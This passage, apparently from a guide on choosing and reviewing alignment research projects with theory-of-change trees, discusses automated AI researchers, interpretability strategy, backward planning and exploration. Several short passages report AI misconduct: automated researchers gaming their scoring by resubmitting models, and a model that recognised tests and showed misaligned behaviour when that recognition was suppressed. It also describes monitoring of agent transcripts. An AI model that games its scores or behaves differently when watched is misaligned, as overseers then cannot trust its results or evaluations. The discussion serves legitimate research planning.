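| Twenty people working on adoption | Every three months | Recalculate A and C |
| A law that makes safety tests compulsory | When it happens | Recalculate, probably move to A |
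| An AI system answers an open-ended alignment question to the satisfaction of experts on it | When it happens | Re-estimate every lowest link |

### AI systems that do alignment research

The last condition is the most likely to force changes throughout the tree. AI systems can already do some alignment research. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures. Public benchmarks can measure all ten, which include deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

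For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the training had closed. The agents could read each other's results and try again. To make cheating harder, the score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

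The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up when another AI system questioned the models over several turns. But the methods were far from fixing the failures completely. In Chen and colleagues' sycophancy comparisons, the full system closed 23–29% of the gap.

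They also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, at $4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

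Chen and colleagues list several other limits. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. Stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. The team also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none of it produced a method that the study reported. Two of the three named researchers have links to Anthropic, which makes the model they used.

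Such work appears to be spreading quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

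Anthropic calculated this figure itself from internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't yet confirm it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which may let them confirm it later. The figure also covers AI research in general, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without the company reaching its results a quarter sooner.

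### Where the agents fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, and asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

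The agents had proposed directions much like the ones the human authors took, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised their drafts in every one of dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. They stopped with more than half of their credit unspent.

These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the model can't explain the different outcomes. The difference is most likely due to whether the agents had a reliable score. Without one, an agent has to judge for itself whether an idea has failed, instead of finding out within the hour.

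Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. After a few months, the researcher should check for an update before relying on this result.

### What becomes scarce

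The researcher's task under B, retraining a small model so that it cheats less on programming tests, is very close to what the automated researchers did. Suppose AI tools do their part of each task ten times faster than she does, and the rest takes as long as before:

| Task | Share of the work the tools can do | Units per week before | Units per week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect false answers for the detector | 60% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
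| B. Retrain a small model | 90% | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| C. Write code and a guide for a safety test | 50% | 0.020 | 0.036 |

B moves from last place to second. C improves least, because half the work is persuading a developer and helping its engineers, but it started so far ahead that it stays first. If the tools' part of the work took no time, B would reach 0.050 and C only 0.040.

The gain on B may not last, because the five hundred people already working on that branch are likely to get the same tools. If they all speed up as much as she does, her week is the same share of the total as before. Under logarithmic returns it then adds the same 0.1 points, and B is worth 0.005 units again. When a task becomes easier for everyone, it is a good choice only for people who get to it early.

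Speeding up some steps also adds to the work at others. Human capacity to review code has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Supervising the agents is a similar problem. Mint reports that one monitoring system at the company flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

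Checking alignment research is harder than checking most code. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about automated research that looks convincing but contains an error nobody notices than about research that finds no solution, since people would know that the second kind had failed. A developer who trusted the flawed research might confidently release a dangerous model. Producing more research makes this problem worse if the number of people able to check it stays the same.

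The ability to choose problems may also become scarcer relative to the ability to solve them. The agents needed somebody to decide which failures mattered and to find good benchmarks for those failures. When they trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A newly discovered failure may have no benchmark at all. The researcher could therefore do more for B by building a test for such a failure than by retraining a model herself, because every automated researcher could then work on it. She would still need a developer to use what they found, so there is still a case for working on adoption.

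### A team that changed its aims

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues explained why they had given up this large subgoal. They kept the root of their tree, which is that very capable AI should go well. Each project now aims at a stepping stone towards the root and has a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether the project is making progress.

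The team's main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. These break a model's internal activity into many separate components that people can hope to interpret. The team reduced the error with which the components reproduced the original activity, but couldn't say what a given error meant for safety. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these components to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The components were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

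A case from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but researchers found that it was recognising them as tests. When they suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best method of suppression came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced a better one.

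Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the old aim was still viable. He pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how networks compute, and argued that real understanding makes it easier to work out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging success by a chosen metric. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides have seen something important and both have missed something.

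Nanda and his colleagues accept part of this. They can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and they want some people to keep trying. They also warn that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss strategic deception. The researcher should check whether her own detector has this flaw.

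A long-time sceptic commented that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. Whether or not that is fair, the team might have saved months if it had written down at the start of 2024 that it would cut back unless sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some useful task by the summer. The team itself says it could have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

When a team like this leaves a branch, the branch also becomes more neglected. If half the people working on it leave and returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of work on it doubles, assuming it is as tractable as before. The branch therefore loses value for those who stay only if the reasons for leaving convince them that it is less than half as tractable as they had thought.

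### Building capacity or working directly

Some tasks are better done early and others late. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), starts from what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what will help. Early work may address the wrong problem, or one that better tools would later make easy, so other things being equal, it is better to wait.

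He then gives four reasons to start early. Changing direction sooner prevents more wasted work. Skills and good organisation help in all the years that follow. An hour spent recruiting people or raising money may produce many more hours later. And some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He thought it plausible that specific research done too soon was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much early as late.

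In 2014 Ord recommended putting more effort into direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks after that. That decade is over. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and many people now expect it sooner. His reasons still help the researcher order her tasks. AI tools may soon make retraining a small model much cheaper, so she loses little by waiting a few months, if there is time. A developer's trust takes time to earn, and she can't make up for a late start by working harder, so she should write to developers now.

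Training is a harder choice. Suppose a ten-week course would make her 20% more productive. She will get more done by taking it if she has more than 60 weeks left, including the course, but she doesn't know how long she has. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that plans should account for this uncertainty. If she thinks 30 weeks and 200 weeks are equally likely, the course gives her the equivalent of 24 weeks of work in the short case and 228 in the long one, an average of 126. Without it, the average is 115. On these numbers she should take the course, even though there is an even chance that she will get less done as a result. The case for the course is stronger if weeks close to the arrival of dangerous AI matter more, provided she finishes it in time.

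### How often to review

The following schedule should suit most people:

- **Every week:** Check progress on the current task and leave the tree alone.
- **After two weeks of open-ended exploration:** Look for evidence that it is leading somewhere. This is the limit that Nanda's team aims for, and it advises extending the time at most once. It also recommends talking to somebody outside the project.
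- **Every three months:** Go through the written conditions, count the people on each branch again and re-estimate the lowest links.
- **Every year:** Redraw the tree from the root on a blank sheet, then compare it with the old one.
- **When a written condition comes true:** Review the links it affects immediately.

Three months is a short time between reviews for a plan of this kind, but in six months Claude's share of leading work rose from almost nothing to a quarter, by Anthropic's count. A one-day review every three months takes about 1.5% of the researcher's working time.

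Reviewing much more often does harm, because her guesses vary even when conditions don't. In the simulation described earlier, C came first 62% of the time, A 29% and B 9%. If she made entirely fresh guesses every Monday, with errors of that size, and always worked on whichever option came first, she would change task in about 52% of weeks without having learned anything. Her real guesses would repeat some of the same errors, so she would switch less often, but still mostly in response to noise.

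Each switch also takes time. Suppose she loses two weeks whenever she starts something new, and a new task looks 25% better than C, yielding 0.025 units a week. She needs at least ten weeks left, including the two she loses, to make up for the lost time. Because her estimates are so rough, she should probably switch only if the new task looks at least 50% better and still does when she checks again a week or so later. These tests don't apply when a condition she wrote down in advance is met, because she has already decided what should change.

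Frequent redrawing does the most harm to projects that produce value only when they are finished. A project that adds six points after 30 weeks is worth 0.2 points a week at the start, but with five weeks to go it is worth 1.2 points for each remaining week. If a researcher compares it with a new idea by its original rate, she will abandon it just when the remaining work is worth the most per week. At every review she should count only the work still to do and check that the points at the end are still worth having.

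She should also keep the old versions of the tree, with dates and a line on why each weight changed. If the weights have moved five times in a year, each time towards whatever she already wanted to do, the record will make that hard to miss.

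## When to set the tree aside

Drawing, weighing and reviewing a tree takes time, and nobody has shown that it makes alignment research better. A good test would have to compare similar researchers who do and don't use trees, for long enough to see whose work mattered. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from people who run or recommend the method.

### Two training programmes

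Refine, the incubator that Shimi ran at Conjecture in 2022, may look like a first test. It aimed to produce researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones, but none of its five participants ended up with such an agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which stayed fairly close to established approaches, and a third was still developing ideas. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before starting.

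But Refine didn't test trees, because its participants mostly discussed two of the organiser's frameworks and got feedback on their ideas. Shimi suggested tree-building only afterwards, in his account for Conjecture, as an exercise that should have come early. He also blamed recruitment, because he had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist sites, which drew people with similar backgrounds. No exercise would have given them a linguist's or sociologist's training. Trees might even have worked against Refine's goal, since people who start from the same root and have read the same things may well arrive at similar plans.

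MATS, a larger programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, did require a theory of change. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes a cohort of 63 scholars. Halfway through the ten-week research phase, each scholar had to submit a plan that named a danger from AI, gave a theory of change for reducing it and set out a project. Ten former scholars graded the plans, and the median grade was 76 out of 100.

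At the end, the scholars rated their improvement on a ten-point scale. The average gain in constructing theories of change was 1.25 points, the smallest of the four that Rocket and colleagues list. Breadth of knowledge rose by 1.93 points, technical depth by 1.53 and research taste by 1.35. These are self-ratings, and there was no comparison group. Even if the 1.25-point gain is accurate, it measures skill at writing theories of change, which somebody could improve without choosing better projects.

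The timing also limited what the plans could change, because by the halfway point scholars already had mentors, most of whom had helped shape the projects. More than half of the final presentations featured interpretability, and MATS decided to reduce that concentration by changing its mix of mentors. The choice of mentors probably influenced what scholars worked on far more than the plans they wrote in week five.

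MATS could test this by asking a random half of a cohort to draw trees before choosing projects. A year later, reviewers who don't know which scholars drew trees would judge the projects. With about 30 people in each half, though, the trial would probably miss anything but a large effect. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if trees lifted the average scholar above roughly three quarters of those who didn't use them. A disappointing result wouldn't mean much unless several cohorts took part.

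Agricultural researchers have used theories of change for longer than alignment researchers have, but know little more about the results. In *Theories of Change for Transformation*, Thornton, Cramer and colleagues review an international programme on farming and climate change that ran until 2021. The programme tried the approach on six projects in 2013–14, then extended it to all its projects. Thornton and colleagues think it helped, but they say that most of the major benefits were learning within project teams and that robust evaluation is still some way off.

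They also don't recommend a theory of change for everything. Basic research on genomes may gain little from one, while a team breeding drought-resistant crops gains a lot, because it has to match the new varieties to what particular farmers need. The same distinction probably holds in alignment. Under C, the researcher has to get a developer to install a safety test. That depends on a few identifiable people, and drawing the tree reminds her to ask what they want. A theorist trying to define deception doesn't have anyone like that to ask yet.

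### Experiments on planning backwards

Psychologists have tested one part of the method, starting from the goal. *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) compared people who planned in chronological order with people who planned backward from the last step. The backward planners were more motivated, had higher expectations of success, felt less time pressure and performed better.

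KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* describes five studies with about 300 students in all. In one, 44 undergraduates planned for an exam. Everyone had to fit in the same 15 activities, such as reading a chapter or reviewing key concepts, so the two groups differed only in the order they planned them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* reports that planning direction made no difference for simple goals.

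Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, were more interested in whether people know when they will finish. In their fourth experiment, people planned a real project of their own with a deadline in the next two weeks. These are the averages for the 125 who finished, in days before the deadline:

| Direction of planning | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Overoptimism |
|---|---|---|---|
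| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Not specified | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

Backward planning nearly eliminated the overoptimism by changing the predictions. The backward planners finished slightly earlier than the others, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Across the four experiments, they also listed somewhat more steps and expected more obstacles.

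A researcher could reasonably use this to estimate how many weeks a task will take, but it is much less useful for choosing the task. In all of these experiments, people already had a goal and more or less knew how to reach it, as a student knows that reading chapter 7 helps with an exam on chapter 7. An alignment researcher choosing what to work on doesn't know which tasks will help.

The experiments also covered short periods. Wiese and colleagues suggest that backward planning could help most with distant projects, because people imagine those in the least detail, but they didn't test this. For her master's thesis, *Started from the future now we're here*, Boulton (2019) asked students to plan towards an ideal future self. Across three studies, she found some evidence that planning backwards raised motivation when that future was close, but none when it was far away. She called the findings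 relatively inconsistent and advised companies to be cautious about selling such exercises.

### Searching for novelty

A more radical objection is that aiming at a distant goal can prevent people from reaching it. The best-known evidence comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which used a program that evolves small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The program tries many networks, keeps those with the best scores, varies them slightly and tries again, up to 250,000 times in a run.

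They compared two ways of scoring. The first rewarded a network for how close its robot ended up to the exit. The second, which they call novelty search, rewarded a network when its robot ended up far from where other robots had ended, regardless of the exit. As a check, they also selected networks at random. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the exit, and in the hard one a robot had to move a long way from the exit before it could reach it.

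| Maze | Reward for closeness | Reward for novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random. The robots crowded into the dead ends nearest the exit, and any robot that set off in the right direction scored worse for it. Novelty search solved the medium maze too, in about a third as many attempts on average as rewarding closeness took.

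Lehman and Stanley explain this with stepping stones, the intermediate results that can lead to the goal. To escape a Chinese finger trap, for example, you first push your fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because closeness to the goal is then a less reliable guide to which way to go.

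In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes Picbreeder, a website where visitors pick pictures they like and a program produces variations on them. Their choices eventually led to a picture of a skull. When a program instead selected pictures for their resemblance to that skull, the results after 30,000 generations were terrible. The pictures that led to the skull didn't look like skulls, and the people who had picked them liked them for other reasons.

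### Mazes and deadlines

The score that failed in the hard maze measured straight-line distance to the exit, which is different from backward mapping. Someone with a map of the maze would trace the route back from the exit and see that it leads away from the exit for a while. The experiment is no evidence against this procedure, so it doesn't show that a researcher should put her tree away and work on whatever seems new, even if alignment is like the hard maze.

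The experiment does provide evidence against always following the largest link weight. Like using thresholds, this favours whatever already partly works, so a researcher who does it behaves like the robots that got stuck in dead ends.

Her tree is also incomplete. Working back from the root, she soon reaches empty boxes, where nobody knows the next step. Exploration makes sense there, and she can still use the upper part of the tree to recognise a useful result.

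The robots could also make far more attempts than a researcher can. When novelty search solved the hard maze, it took about 35,000 attempts on average, while a human researcher may complete a few dozen projects in a career. The number of attempts also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30,000. If every attempt had the same chance of success, which would produce a similar spread, only about a quarter of runs would have finished within 10,000 attempts. Exploration can therefore be a poor choice for someone with a deadline, even if it would almost always succeed eventually.

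AI agents that run experiments for a few dollars an hour make exploration cheaper, at least where somebody can score the results. In the maze, a robot counted as successful when it came within five units of the exit. But an alignment researcher who found an important stepping stone might not recognise it, and her reviewers might not either.

In the runs without outer walls, the robots could leave the maze, and novelty search nearly always failed because wandering off in a slightly different direction across empty space always counted as new. A researcher guided only by curiosity has the same problem. There is always something new to learn about neural networks, and most of it has nothing to do with whether anyone can trust one. She can limit her exploration to a question from her tree, such as why models give false answers to questions they can answer correctly.

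The researcher doesn't need fine distinctions between her ideas to explore well, as long as she avoids spending a fourth week on something very like the first three. Lehman and Stanley also tried treating all robots that ended in the same square of a grid as identical. Even with only 16 squares, novelty search solved the hard maze, though it took about three times as long.

### Curiosity in alignment research

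Shimi firmly favors working backwards. He thinks the key difficulty is "finding what needs to be done concretely to solve alignment". Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind take a similar approach, using proxy tasks and limiting open-ended exploration to two weeks.

Leo Gao is closer to the other side. He defended the aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks after Nanda's team gave it up. He also wants to make AI safe, rather than follow curiosity for its own sake, but he would pursue understanding before anyone can say exactly how a developer will use it. The two sides disagree mainly about how long a researcher should go without a result relevant to safety.

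Whether to explore depends largely on how many others are exploring. A field of 500 loses very little if one person follows a hunch for a year, and everyone can use what she finds, but if all 500 do so, nobody installs the safety tests. MATS handles this at the level of the group. When it picks mentors, it asks which research is likely to reduce risk the most, but it also considers an agenda's "exploration value", including whether it could open up a new way of thinking if the present ones fail. Rocket and colleagues call the result a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

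MATS also worries that, with about 60 scholars in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it could shift the whole field by favouring one style of research. A popular tree could do the same. If everyone copied its weights, they would all choose the same task, and nobody would work on the branches that the tree's author had undervalued.

A theory-of-change tree divides alignment into smaller parts, so a researcher who agrees with Armstrong that alignment doesn't divide this way will get little from one.

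### A story for every project

A donor dividing $600 among small charitable projects wrote that theories of change hardly affected his choices, because somebody can always write a story in which any project achieves any goal. He preferred a short account with one or two pieces of evidence, and he liked to see that people had already put in a few months of work. A reader who works in global health agreed that judging projects by these documents rewards the best storytellers. This reader expects a plan to make sense but gives no extra credit for a brilliant one.

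The complaint is fair, and the incentives in alignment make the problem worse. Many MATS scholars reused parts of their research plans in grant applications, and the plans' grades occasionally affected who could stay on for the programme's extension. This gives scholars an incentive to write the theory of change that makes their current project look best.

It is easy to use a tree to justify a project you already like without meaning to. Suppose somebody enjoys a mathematical problem and connects it to the root through six steps, each of which he thinks has a 70% chance of holding. No single step sounds far-fetched, so the whole story is persuasive, but the chance that all six hold is only about 12%. That may still be better than the alternatives, but he can't know unless he works out their chances in the same way, and people who are fond of a project seldom do.

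The usual reply is that a written link can be checked, unlike a vague conviction that the work is important. This is true of the lower links. The researcher will know within a few weeks whether any developer will look at her safety test, and within a year whether managers act on the results. But she may never learn how much their actions lowered the risk of a catastrophe. A theory of change therefore does little to prevent wishful thinking near the top of the tree, where the weights are also least reliable.

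A researcher can test her tree by writing an equally careful path for a project she dislikes. If that path is just as convincing, the tree isn't helping her choose, and she should give more weight to evidence that is harder to invent, such as what she has already finished and who has used it. A tree she drew before she had a project is also better evidence than one she drew to defend it.

The donor also wanted applicants to show that they were looking for better feedback and had a realistic idea of what failure would look like. The researcher's written conditions for dropping C show both, and would probably have impressed him more than the rest of her tree.

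### Newcomers

Someone new to alignment has the least reason to trust their own tree. They can copy the upper part from a published tree, but the lowest links depend on how quickly they make progress on each kind of task, which they don't know yet. The quickest way to find out is to try several tasks for a week or two each.

In rough outline, Nanda ran his part of MATS by giving 30 people some weeks of remote training, then having them work in pairs on a two-week research sprint. He chose ten to continue, based mainly on the sprint. Through it, he learned which people he wanted, and each participant learned something about whether they liked the work.

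A newcomer can also borrow an experienced person's judgement. One MATS scholar thought their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on directions. Another, whose mentor mostly stayed out of the project, enjoyed the freedom but would have liked more involvement. Working on a mentor's problem means accepting the mentor's tree for a few months, which is reasonable for someone who can't yet draw a better one. They should still ask the mentor to explain the links in the tree, because otherwise they will learn how to do the task but not how to choose the next one.

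Learning can justify a task that looks poor on the tree. Suppose a newcomer can spend ten weeks on a task worth 0.020 units a week, or on a harder one worth only 0.005 that will make all later work 5% more productive. Choosing the harder task gives up 0.15 units over the ten weeks. If later work is also worth 0.020 units a week, the productivity gain adds 0.001 units a week, which makes up the loss after another 150 weeks. A newcomer who expects to have five years should probably take the harder task, but not one who expects to have only two.

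### Dividing the time

The researcher has 40 weeks and a best task, C, worth 0.020 units a week. An extra week of exploration is worth its cost as long as

p × g × (weeks left afterwards) > 1

where p is the chance that the week turns up a better task, and g is how much better that task would be, so that g = 1 means twice as good. She guesses that p is 5% in the first week, that it falls by a quarter after each week without a find, and that a find would be twice as good as C. The product is 1.95 for the first week, 1.43 for the second, 1.04 for the third and 0.76 for the fourth. She should explore for up to three weeks and then start on C.

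After subtracting the work on C that she gives up, this gains her about 0.028 units on average, which is roughly a week and a half of ordinary work. If she spread the same three weeks over 15 weeks, at a day a week, she would gain about 0.012 units, because she would have less time left to use whatever she found. If she has fewer than about 21 weeks left at the start, she should skip exploration and work on C.

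A small chance of a much better find can change the answer. If she thinks a week has only a 1% chance of a find, but that the find would be five times as good as C, the product for the first week is still 1.56. Many people explore in alignment for this reason, but how good the find would be is also the easiest number to exaggerate.

A sensible rule for someone with an established task is to explore first, for up to a tenth of the time available, then keep half a day a week for anything odd that comes up during the main work. The half day, which isn't derived from the formula, is included because people often notice good questions while doing something else and forget them if they have no time set aside to pursue them. A newcomer should spend about a third of their first year exploring, since it also shows them what they are good at. Someone who can't find a task on the tree that they could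 do well should explore full time, in two-week blocks, until they have one.

A few unsuccessful weeks don't mean that the division is wrong, because by the researcher's own guesses, she will find nothing in three weeks of exploration nearly nine times out of ten. She should judge the division by how the tree changes. If after a year she has changed only weights, without adding a branch or a task she hadn't thought of before, she is probably exploring too little. The same is true if every task on the tree came from somebody else's list.

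She is probably exploring too much if she keeps extending the time, can't say which question on the tree an exploration belongs to, or finds that nobody else has used any of it, even to rule something out. The clearest sign would be that she has put off writing to the developers, an afternoon's work, for a month because exploring is more fun.
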